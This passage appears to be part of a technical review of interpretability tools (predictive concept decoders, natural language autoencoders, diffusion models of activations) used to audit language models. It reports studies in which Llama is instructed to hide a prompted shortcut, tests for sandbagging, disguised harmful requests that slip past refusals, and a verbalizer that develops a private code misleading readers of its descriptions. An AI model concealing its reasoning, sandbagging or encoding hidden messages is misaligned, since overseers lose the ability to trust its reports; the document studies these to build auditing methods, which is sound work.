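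−[ln *p*(*s*₁ | *z*) + ln *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *z*) + … + ln *p*(*s*₁₆ | *s*₁, …, *s*₁₅, *z*)]

where *s*₁ to *s*₁₆ are the suffix tokens and *z* stands for all 16 encoded vectors.

Suppose the prefix introduces a vet, the middle describes her washing her hands and opening a door, and the suffix mentions a dog. The word "vet" is not in the middle, but attention can carry that information into the middle's activations. If the encoder passes it to the decoder and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the loss falls by ln 10, or about 2.3. Because the two train together, the encoder improves as well as the decoder.

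The decoder learns to predict what the author of the web page wrote, not what the target model would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match the target model's predictions, but the results were slightly worse. The task also mostly rewards recovering the preceding words, a weakness that Bauer and colleagues found in the web text used for activation oracles.

### Keeping features active

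As in SAEs, many features die during training. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third did so. Adapting the SAE remedy of training dead features on the leftover error would mean running the decoder twice as often, so Huang and colleagues use a cheaper auxiliary loss. They count a feature as dead if it has not been among the top 16 for any of the last million tokens. For each activation *x*, they pick the 500 dead features that come closest to being active and add this term to the loss:

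−(*ε*/500) · (sum of *w*ᵢ · *x* over the 500 features)

Here *w*ᵢ is the feature's row of *W*, and *ε* is 0.0001. Lowering this loss moves each *w*ᵢ slightly towards *x*. If a training step adds *δx* to *w*ᵢ, the feature's strength on that activation rises by *δ*|*x*|². Eventually the feature may reach the top 16 on some activation, and from then on the main loss can train it too. With this loss added, more than 90% of the features stayed active in the same run.

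Two simpler remedies did not work: rescaling all the rows of *W* to the same length, and starting training with many active features and gradually reducing the number to 16.

### How the features compare with an SAE's

Huang and colleagues evaluated the features for quality and coverage. To measure quality, they labelled 400 random features with the pipeline from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and tested how well the labels predicted the features' activity on new text. To measure coverage, they checked whether the strength of any single feature could distinguish users who differed in a given attribute, such as marital status, and repeated this for a set of attributes.

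PCDs trained on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens improved on both measures until about 100 million tokens, then began to level off. Without the auxiliary loss, quality stopped improving between 36 and 72 million tokens, and coverage fell.

SAEs trained on the same data did not level off in the same way. Below 36 million tokens, PCDs with 16 active features scored better than SAEs with either 16 or 50. With more data, the SAEs with 50 active features scored better than the PCDs. These SAEs use about three times as many features per activation as the PCDs, which makes each explanation longer, but giving a PCD more active features improved its scores little or not at all.

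To find the cause of the plateau, the researchers trained two hybrids that have the usual form of an SAE but learn to preserve the target model's predictions instead of its activations. The target model runs once normally and once with the reconstructed activations, and training minimizes the difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities. One hybrid was trained on predictions for the middle tokens and the other on predictions for the suffix. Both levelled off like the PCD, and their coverage even declined with more data. Since neither has a language model decoder of its own, the plateau probably comes from training on predictions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this objective may be too easy, leaving the encoder little to learn from once the predictions are good enough.

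The other experiments use the 72-million-token PCD. That is little training data by SAE standards, which may affect how far one should trust a particular list of features. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovers much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million, but learning the same features again in a second run takes more data. If PCDs are similar, a retrained PCD could give equally good answers from a noticeably different dictionary.

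### Learning to answer questions

After training the PCD to continue web text, Huang and colleagues trained it to answer questions. They froze the encoder and trained the decoder on SynthSys, a dataset from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They kept web text as half of the training data so that the decoder would not forget its earlier task.

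Each SynthSys example has a system message that reveals an attribute of the user and a user message whose answer depends on that attribute. For instance, the system message might indicate that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. Choi and colleagues use the target model's replies to determine what it has inferred about the user. If it recommends a dress for a friend's wedding, it has probably inferred that the user is a woman. GPT-4.1-mini reads the replies and assigns a probability to each possible value of the attribute.

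An example stays in the dataset only if the correct value gets the highest probability and this probability is more than 0.01 higher than it is without the system message. The comparison is necessary because models have default assumptions. For example, Llama tends to assume that a user is American, so a reply suited to an American doesn't show that Llama used the system message.

The PCD receives activations from the user message only. In one test example, the system message describes the user as a woman, and the user asks about brain fog. The decoder has to identify whether the assistant assumes the user is female, male, non-binary or none of these. The question does not indicate the user's gender, so the decoder needs information that attention has carried from the system message into these activations.

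Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. With little pretraining, the PCD was much less accurate than a LatentQA decoder, which receives the whole activation. From 36 million tokens onwards, the two were about equally accurate. A third version, which kept the encoder fixed to the weights of the best SAE throughout training, performed poorly. Apparently, an encoder that has learned to preserve activations doesn't produce output that this decoder can use well, even when the decoder can adapt to it.

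### What the decoder reads and what people read

Features that work well for the decoder are not necessarily easier for people to understand. In the brain fog example, one active feature is labelled with words such as "her", "girl" and "she", which makes sense. In an example with a male user, the active features include some labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person might guess that these indicate a man, but the labels only describe names.

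Joint training could make this worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained small natural language autoencoders on synthetic text whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer developed a private code, using false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A reconstructor trained separately relied on this wording far less.

A different model labels each of a PCD's features using only texts that activate it, so the encoder and decoder cannot jointly produce a misleading label. But the decoder could still learn to use a feature for something its label doesn't cover. One way to test this would be to give another language model only the labels and check whether it can answer the same questions.

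### Hidden hints

The hidden-hint study tests whether a PCD can reveal a shortcut that the target model conceals. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for prime numbers from the 9,950th to the 9,999th and confirmed that it had not memorised them. They then put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut" and told Llama to pretend it had worked out the number itself, and Llama answered correctly.

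The decoder received the activations from this prompt and the question "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The researchers sampled ten answers for each prime, and GPT-5-mini judged whether they revealed the hint. A PCD with its bottleneck removed did best, closely followed by LatentQA. The normal PCD began to have some success only at 72 million training tokens. Asking Llama directly worked much worse, because it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick.

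The comparison with Llama's own answers makes the result look more impressive than it is. Llama was following an instruction to hide the hint, and any language model that could read the prompt would have found the hint. One of the PCD's answers repeats the phrase "top-secret shortcut" and mentions the advice to pretend. The decoder may therefore have recovered some of the prompt's wording without detecting whether Llama used the hint. The study also tests only prompts that contain a hint, so it doesn't measure how often the decoder would report a shortcut when there was none.

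### Injected concepts

In the injected-concept study, the text contains no clue about the concept. The design follows Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Claude Opus 4 detected concepts injected into its own activations about 20% of the time.

For each of 58 concepts, GPT-5-mini wrote two short passages with similar wording, only one of which hinted at the concept. For "dog", a passage about floppy ears and chasing toys might be paired with one about having children and chasing dreams. The difference between the activations for the two passages gives a direction for the concept. Huang and colleagues added this direction to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts.

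The PCD named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA did, although neither had trained on steered activations. It also did much better than Llama, which received the injection both in the user's message and while writing its answer. With more training, the normal PCD matched the version without a bottleneck. For "trumpets" it described music and musical instruments, including trumpets, but it still made mistakes, such as saying for "dog" that the assistant was thinking about virtual assistants.

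This is better evidence that the decoder uses the activations, because recovering the word "Hi" would not help it. However, a strong artificial vector added to an almost empty message may be far easier to detect than a concept the model represents in ordinary use.

The researchers also checked whether a person could identify the concept from the features alone. They took the 16 features whose encoder weights had the largest dot products with the injected direction, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the features' labels matched the concept. Both the PCD and the best SAE reliably had at least one related feature among the 16, but more of the SAE's features were directly relevant. Huang and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying activations. This counts against joint training if sparse features are meant for people to inspect.

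### Removing the bottleneck

Sixteen features per token can leave out information the decoder needs. To measure this, Huang and colleagues removed the encoder after training and gave the decoder the raw activations, which it had never received. This improved results on the user attributes for the PCD trained on 18 million tokens but worsened them for those trained on 36 and 72 million, so the encoder seems to get better at passing on the relevant information with more training.

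Removing the bottleneck also improved the detection of hidden hints. In a study of harmful requests disguised to get past the target model's refusals, PCDs recognised the harmful aim more often on average than LatentQA or the target model. For one kind of disguise, however, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the success rate.

A PCD with its bottleneck removed has the same architecture as LatentQA and was trained on the same text and questions, yet it usually did better. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on sparse features makes the decoder use finer details. If so, a bottleneck could be worth using in training even for someone who only wants good answers. However, removing it afterwards also removes the list of features to check. For example, the PCD version that did best on hidden hints has no such list, so nobody can trace its answers.

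### Tracing an answer to features

The bottleneck lets a researcher look up which features were active when the decoder gave a surprising answer. Huang and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests that Llama refused, usually citing the user's safety. They gave the decoder the activations and asked, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half the time, the decoder mentioned legal liability.

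In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active features had a label that mentions legal or formal contexts and circumstances of responsibility. This gives the decoder's answer some support. The decoder is a language model, so it could have generated a plausible story about liability from its general knowledge of chatbots and companies. But the label came from a separate process that had no access to the decoder's answers. If the story were unrelated to the activations, there would be no particular reason for a feature with this label to be among the most active.

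The two pieces of evidence are only partly independent, though, because the decoder bases its answer on the active features. Their agreement may show which features led the decoder to mention liability, but not whether Llama refused because of liability. A request for help with a crime is likely to activate features related to law in any model that represents the concept of crime. Llama could represent the legal context and still refuse for another reason, just as an activation can contain "Texas" without any later layer using it.

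The figure of 48 out of 50 is also less informative than it looks. Suppose the decoder mentioned liability in exactly 25 cases. The feature was inactive in only two cases, so it must have been active in at least 23 of the 25 that mentioned liability and at least 23 of the 25 that didn't, whether or not it influenced the answer. Its presence therefore can't explain why the decoder mentioned liability in some cases and not others, although its strength might. The label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the feature could be common in requests of every kind. Running the encoder on 50 harmless requests would show whether it is.

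Showing that the legal feature causes Llama to refuse would require an intervention, such as suppressing the feature and checking whether Llama still refuses. This is harder than with an SAE, because each SAE feature has a decoder direction in the target model's activation space. The vectors in *E* are inputs for the PCD's decoder, so a researcher would first have to find a corresponding direction in the target model, perhaps starting from the encoder's weights.

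Choi and colleagues require this kind of evidence for beliefs about users. In their view, an extracted belief should match the target model's behaviour, and changing the belief should change the behaviour. Their LatentQA decoders could often read beliefs from one middle layer, but reliable steering required a decoder that read all the layers, whereas the PCD reads only one.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test directly why a model refused, and their summary calls the finding preliminary. They have better support for a second example, in which Llama wrongly says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and features related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work at Transluce had found that suppressing neurons related to dates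 corrects such errors. This is good evidence that dates contribute to the mistake, and it supports the decoder's answer. But those neurons were found by another method, so the result doesn't show that the PCD's own features affect Llama.

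## Reconstructing activations through a written description

The features of a PCD still need labels before anyone can read them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this step by using English text as the code. Its verbalizer writes a description of one activation, and its reconstructor reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both models to make the reconstruction more accurate, so it requires many activations but no correct descriptions of them.

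Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed a very similar one and tried it on Qwen3-8B. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a related architecture called a "Consistency Lens".

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models begin as copies of the target model, and the verbalizer keeps all of the target's layers. The verbalizer is given a fixed prompt to write four or five short pieces of text about a vector. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder in this prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale the activation to a fixed length, much longer than a normal embedding. As a rule of thumb, they use the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer the activation comes from. They suspect that a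 long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process it.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. *NLA Models*, kitft's collection of released NLAs, lists the reconstructor for layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B at 47 billion parameters. The reconstructor processes the description inside a short prompt, and an affine map then multiplies its activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that the map is necessary because the reconstructor's activation comes from a model that has just processed a description, while the original came from a model partway through some other text. The two activations lie in different regions of the same space, and the affine map maps one region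 to the other.

Training rescales the original *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ* to length 1, so the loss depends only on the angle between them:

|*h* − *ĥ*|² = 2(1 − cos(*h*, *ĥ*))

The loss is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. It ignores the length of the reconstruction, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out.

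A high cosine similarity can correspond to a modest FVE. If the rescaled activations had a variance of 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 would require an average loss of 0.15, or an average cosine of about 0.925. Chalnev's average cosine of around 0.8 is therefore not necessarily better than an FVE of 0.7.

### Starting from summaries

Both models need a warm start before joint training, because an unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense about an injected activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The last feature had to describe the very end of the text. One text is about a political purge in Korea and stops partway through the name "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the cabinet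 meeting that the text is about to describe, and the unfinished name.

The verbalizer then learns to write each summary from the activation at the text's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude never receives the activation, so the summaries are guesses about what a model might be representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly web-style text, because a conversation could lead Claude to also guess at the assistant's motives. The summaries are written as short paragraphs with headings, and this style persists through the rest of training.

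### Why the two models learn differently

At each step of the joint training, the verbalizer samples descriptions for a batch of activations. The reconstructor learns to predict each original activation from its description, which is ordinary regression. A small change to the reconstructor's weights makes a small change to the loss, so gradient descent can adjust every weight.

This does not work for the verbalizer, because sampled text sits between its weights and the loss. Suppose a small change to its weights raises the probability of the word "Texas" from 60% to 61%. The sampled word will almost always stay the same, so the reconstruction doesn't change. Occasionally a different word comes out and the reconstruction jumps. The loss for a sampled description therefore has no useful slope with respect to the verbalizer's weights. Chalnev tried Gumbel-Softmax, which treats sampling as if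 it were smooth when calculating gradients, but had not got it to work.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished description. The reward *r*(*z*) for a description *z* is the negative of its reconstruction loss, and the verbalizer's average reward on an activation *h* is the sum of *p*(*z* | *h*) · *r*(*z*) over all possible descriptions. The sampled text changes in jumps, but these probabilities change smoothly with the weights. The gradient of the average reward is

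average over sampled *z* of *r*(*z*) · ∇ ln *p*(*z* | *h*)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the verbalizer's weights. In practice, training samples some descriptions, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable.

For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several descriptions of the same activation. The table shows a group of four descriptions for the last token of the Dallas prompt, with both the descriptions and the cosines invented for illustration.

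| Description | Cosine | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Texas, with "Austin" likely to follow | 0.90 | −0.2 | +1.26 |
| The capital of Oklahoma, with a city name likely to follow | 0.85 | −0.3 | +0.63 |
| A statement about American geography | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| A recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.70 | −0.6 | −1.26 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is −0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.158, so the first description gets (−0.2 + 0.4)/0.158, or about 1.26. Training makes descriptions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If the mean were not subtracted, the update would lower the probability of every sampled description, including the best, because all the rewards are negative.

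In this example, training makes the false claim about Oklahoma more likely and the vague but true statement about geography less likely. The reward doesn't check whether a description is true. GRPO also gives every token in a description the same advantage, so "Oklahoma" gets as much credit as "capital". Chalnev suggests using the reconstructor's gradients to work out how much each token contributed.

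The reward doesn't require readable English either. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore penalize the verbalizer when its next-token probabilities move far from those it had after the warm start. They also apply a logarithm to the reward, originally to limit the influence of very large errors. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but produced considerably better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

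### How much the descriptions recover

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. Independent results vary a lot. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise in FVE from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps. The LessWrong post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes another run on the same target model, in which FVE rose only from 0.185 to 0.413.

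Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also became more informative, using five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Some cover general classification or traits of the user, such as occupation, and another covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives a worse answer. In the hint test, the target model processes about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The marked options are either all correct or all wrong, and the description should reveal which.

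Performance on the tests improved during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the rise in Opus 4.6's classification accuracy from 83% to 86%. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but did best on four of the five tests. This may be due to differences between the target models, but it means FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs across models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the full input would probably score highly on every test. They use the tests to compare stages of training and don't claim that NLAs are the best tool for these tasks.

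Another experiment gave less encouraging results for the joint training. Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four stages of training were fine-tuned on LatentQA data to answer questions. All of them did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations, but the verbalizer from just after the warm start sometimes beat the ones with more training. Pretraining a model to write the tokens that precede an activation, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their oracles, was often about as good and took less compute.

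### What it costs

For Gemma-3-27B, the joint training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each. That is 576 GPU-hours, not including the warm start.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit, and transcripts in real audits are often longer, so an auditor has to choose which parts to examine. Running an NLA on everything a model writes during its own reinforcement learning is impractical.

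### Giving the verbalizer more to work with

The original method also uses only one activation from one layer, which may miss information stored elsewhere. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs of this with Qwen3-8B. They trained a standard NLA on layer 24 and applied it to the models from Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test. For six of the 20 words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had never been trained on that layer.

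Their first change gives the verbalizer 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still produces only the layer 24 activation, because making it reconstruct other layers brought no clear benefit. The new NLA was better at revealing those six words and at naming concepts injected at layer 12, and did about as well or better on the other tests.

The second change adds a summary of the earlier tokens. An attention layer gives each earlier position *s* a weight proportional to

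exp(*τ* · cos(*h*ₜ, *K* *h*ₛ))

where *h*ₜ is the current activation, *h*ₛ the earlier one, *K* a learned matrix and *τ* a learned number. If *τ* were 5, a position with a cosine of 0.8 would get about seven times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.4. The layer multiplies each earlier activation by a second learned matrix, and the weighted average of the results becomes a 29th input. This helped the NLA identify the period in which a book was written, but otherwise made little difference.

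To reduce the number of descriptions needed, Bazzani and Mossing also tried describing the average activation over a window of tokens, so that one description could cover, for example, 64 tokens. This works better when the relevant information is spread across the window. In a window of 16 tokens, a signal present at every token keeps its full strength in the average while the noise around it partly cancels out, but a signal present at only one token is reduced to a sixteenth of its strength.

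Both effects appeared in the tests. The secret words showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows found them less often. In another test, Qwen invented a result because a tool it needed was broken. Signs that it represented the result as fake were spread throughout the invented passage, and wider windows revealed them more often until the window became longer than the passage. Training the NLA on a mixture of window sizes from 1 to 256 improved its results on wide windows for secret words and injected concepts, without making it worse at describing single tokens.

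Their last change was to add an accuracy score to the reward for 50 extra steps at the end of training. A language model scored how well each description's claims matched the text. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing had used such a reward throughout training, the descriptions had mostly become vaguer.

### When better reconstruction stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing followed their test scores through 500 steps of joint training, averaged over 12 runs. Every score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but some of the other scores did not:

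- Revealing secret words and injected concepts kept getting better for most of the training.
- Estimating a blog author's age stayed about the same, as did recognising whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
- Identifying a book's historical period got worse, as did naming a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula, behind an answer that Qwen had given to a maths problem without showing any working.

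They think the declines may reflect competition for space in the description. Details about the text near the activation may help the reconstructor more than the method behind a maths answer does, so training gradually replaces the method with those details. In one of their experiments, a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA with activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. The copying had no clear effect on its test scores, but it suggests that an NLA can get much of its FVE by repeating text the auditor can already see.

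For hints, they suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Their test is harder than the original hint test because the judge has to work out whether Qwen would have answered correctly without the hint, which is not a fact about the text. Denamganaï's results suggest instead that the descriptions leave this information out, at least in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In a similar test on those models, a linear probe could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but judges given the NLA's descriptions recovered little of this.

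Chalnev found the same kind of loss. Given a description, the reconstructor picked the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But when a language model used the descriptions to classify the original texts, it always did worse than a linear probe on the activations. It scored 72.5% on sentiment, against 88.5% for the probe. On telling languages apart, it scored 50.7%, close to guessing, against 99.5% for the probe. Even after training on multilingual text, the score from descriptions was only 78.5%.

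Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing identification from explanation. A sentence can contain enough information to single out an activation without correctly stating what the activation represents. Denamganaï proves the stronger result that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader of the descriptions learns the truth. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "Texas" and "Oklahoma" in all its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before processing the text. The reconstructions would be exactly as good, but a reader would get the wrong state.

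This does not mean that a real NLA has such a code, and the warm start makes an outright swap unlikely. But even without one, two sets of descriptions can have almost the same FVE and differ greatly in how far a reader can rely on them. In the LessWrong run on Qwen3.6-27B, FVE more than doubled, yet language model judges preferred the later descriptions only 54.5% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. The run then continued for 800 more steps with an added reward for naming people, numbers and other specifics that occur in the text. The share of specifics in the descriptions that occurred in the text rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE hardly moved, from 0.413 to 0.419. The check only looks for exact matches, so copying could account for some of the gain.

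### English text compared with an SAE code

An SAE describes an activation as a set of separate concepts, each with an amount. It might list features for Russian, English and the user without indicating how they are related. A written description can state the relation, for example that the user is writing in English but is probably a native Russian speaker. It can also describe concepts that the SAE has no feature for. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may also be able to use information that is not stored along a single direction, which an SAE would miss.

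English is much worse at conveying exact quantities. Chalnev tested activations taken just before the target model answered simple sums with two-digit results. A linear probe always identified the first digit of the answer, but the descriptions contained that digit only 52% of the time and often included the same few numbers regardless of the sum. An SAE code, by contrast, gives each feature a numerical strength.

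The SAE code is also far easier to trace than an NLA's description. As with an activation oracle, nobody can tell which part of the activation led the NLA's verbalizer to make a claim, or whether it inferred the claim from something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's claims, but support was hard to measure because the claims were often more specific than the features.

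Running a verbalizer takes far more compute than running an SAE. For an activation from Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE encoder with 131,000 features needs about 540 million multiplications. Writing 500 tokens with a verbalizer the size of Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly 4 trillion, more than 7,000 times as many. Someone has to label the SAE's features first, but each label can be reused on every later activation.

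SAEs and NLAs can also be combined. Lin and Chanin (2026) of Neuronpedia gave SAE feature directions to the verbalizer of an existing NLA for Gemma-3-27B, without further training, and some of the descriptions it produced matched the texts that activate those features. They describe the test as very unscientific and don't know why it works. When they instead gave a feature's label to the reconstructor, the vector it produced almost always had a very low cosine similarity to the feature's direction. The reconstructor had been trained only to produce whole activations, which usually contain many features.

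## Diffusion models that generate activations or images

A diffusion model trained on a target model's activations can generate similar ones from random noise, whereas an NLA's reconstructor generates them from text. Luo and colleagues call their diffusion model a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). It makes steered activations more realistic, and some of its internal units may be interpretable features, but it doesn't produce explanations.

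### How the model learns

A GLP trains on the same kind of data as an SAE, in this case the activations from one middle layer on a billion tokens of web text. Training first rescales the numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then mixes each activation *z*₀ with random noise *ε*:

*z*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tε*

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the activation to pure noise, with velocity *ε* − *z*₀. The network receives only the mixture and *t*, and its output *û* is an estimate of that velocity. The loss is

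|*û* − (*ε* − *z*₀)|²

Generation starts from pure noise and takes small steps, each to a slightly lower noise level *t*′:

*z*(*t*′) = *z*(*t*) + *û* · (*t*′ − *t*)

Suppose an activation were a single number, 2, and the noise were −1. Halfway between them, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. With the correct velocity, one step would recover the activation: 0.5 + (−3)(0 − 0.5) = 2. But many other pairs of activation and noise also give 0.5, so the network can at best estimate the average velocity over all of them. This estimate is good enough for a short step, after which the network makes a new estimate from a less noisy mixture.

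The network is a stack of MLP blocks modelled on Llama's. It has no attention layers because it processes each token's activation separately. The version for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters.

### Comparison with SAEs

Luo and colleagues checked the quality of the generated activations by comparing 50,000 of them with 50,000 real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which depends only on each set's mean and covariance (how its numbers vary together). It would miss any other difference between the sets. For Llama 8B, the distance was 5.93 for the GLP and 6.91 for an SAE's reconstructions, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. The SAE had the easier task because it started from real activations, while the GLP started from noise. The gap between their distances was much larger for Llama 1B, where the best GLP scored 0.53 and the SAE 1.99.

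They also mixed real activations with noise up to *t* = 0.5, denoised them in 20 steps, and ran Llama 8B with the denoised activations. Its loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 with the SAE's reconstructions. These increases lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 5% and 18%, respectively.

This comparison is biased toward the GLP. Researchers choose the noise level, and with no noise the activation would be unchanged. The half-noised activation also still has 4,096 numbers, while the SAE must reconstruct the activation from a short list of features. The purpose of an SAE is to provide that list, and a GLP provides no equivalent.

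### Repairing a steered activation

When strong steering has produced an unrealistic activation, the GLP can move it back towards the normal range:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale the result and mix it with noise, usually up to *t* = 0.5.
3. Denoise it in 20 steps, from *t* = 0.5 to *t* = 0.
4. Undo the rescaling and return the activation to the target model.

The procedure comes from SDEdit, a method for making edited images look realistic. Adding more noise lets the GLP correct the activation more, but also erases more of the original content.

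An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose two of an activation's numbers are always equal and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Steering changes (1, 1) to (3, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally. Mixing in the noise gives (1.5, 0.5) plus a random amount. A perfect denoiser removes the difference between the two numbers, because real activations have none. The result is a possible activation again and averages about (1.6, 1.6), which is still higher than before steering.

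Luo and colleagues tested the repair on 500 random SAE directions in Llama 8B, with five instructions for each and a range of steering strengths. A judge model scored how fluent the text was and how well it matched the feature's Neuronpedia label. With the repair, the text matched the label better at the same level of fluency. Some features therefore seem to steer badly because steering makes the activations unrealistic, even if their labels are right. A good label could fail a test that scores it by amplifying the feature if the steering breaks the model.

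The repaired text can still be poor. In one example, the researchers amplified a feature labeled as being about increases and changes in data while the model answered a question about what to do in Okinawa. Without the repair, the model described a suspension bridge with contradictory measurements. With it, the model wrote about temperature differences between Okinawa and other parts of Japan, which fits the label but doesn't answer the question. The two settings used for these outputs had average fluency scores of 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2.

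The repair also improved steering towards personas and positive sentiment. In the sentiment test, it helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. But the repair makes causal claims harder to interpret, because the effect on the output comes from both the feature's direction and the GLP's corrections. Isolating the direction's effect also requires the result without the repair.

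### Candidate features inside the GLP

The GLP's own MLP blocks contain units that Luo and colleagues call meta-neurons. To find out whether single meta-neurons track recognisable concepts, they used 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. For each task, they picked the most predictive unit and trained a classifier on its value alone. They did the same with SAE features, MLP neurons and the individual numbers of the residual stream. The table gives the average AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5:

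| Type of unit | Llama 1B, one unit | Llama 8B, one unit | Llama 8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Residual stream numbers | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Meta-neurons lose their advantage when the classifier can use all the units. The GLP has concentrated more of the information about these concepts in single units but hasn't added any. MLP neurons came second, ahead of SAE features, which fits the argument for reading neurons directly.

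The best unit for baseball had an AUROC of 0.99, and the passages that activated it most were all about baseball. The best unit for contradiction reached only 0.74. One of its top passages describes yellow as a favourite colour, but "Not so much" when it is pollen on the driveway.

These results make meta-neurons good candidates for features, but they come from searches for concepts chosen in advance. The Llama 8B GLP has 98,304 meta-neurons, and the tests provide little evidence about how many of the rest are meaningful. Each would still need a label. Unlike an SAE feature, a meta-neuron also has no decoder direction that can simply be added to an activation, because its effect passes through the rest of a nonlinear network.

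### A scaling law

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs of several sizes on Llama 1B and found that the loss *L* depends on training compute *C*, measured in arithmetic operations, as follows:

*L* = 0.52 + 435.1 / *C*^0.169

The formula gives a minimum possible loss of 0.52, and each 60-fold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and that minimum. For example, increasing compute from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations lowers the loss from about 1.10 to 0.81. Steering and single-unit classification both improved as the loss fell, and neither had clearly levelled off. In contrast, NLAs kept getting better at reconstruction after some of their other scores had stopped improving.

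The law covers only one small target model, Llama 1B, and the largest GLP has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as that model. If large models also needed GLPs about three times their size, training those GLPs would be very expensive.

### Adding a text description

A GLP takes no instructions, so the steering vector must come from elsewhere. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model that also receives a text description, such as "Be concise and harmless". To edit an activation, the model runs the denoising process partway backwards using a description of the activation's current state, then forwards using a description of the desired state. Going further back allows a larger change.

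The same model can classify activations. It adds some noise to an activation, then removes it under each candidate label, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", and picks the label with the smallest reconstruction error. This comes closer to an explanation than anything the GLP does, but the method can only choose from the labels it is given, so it has the same problem as an activation oracle with a list of options.

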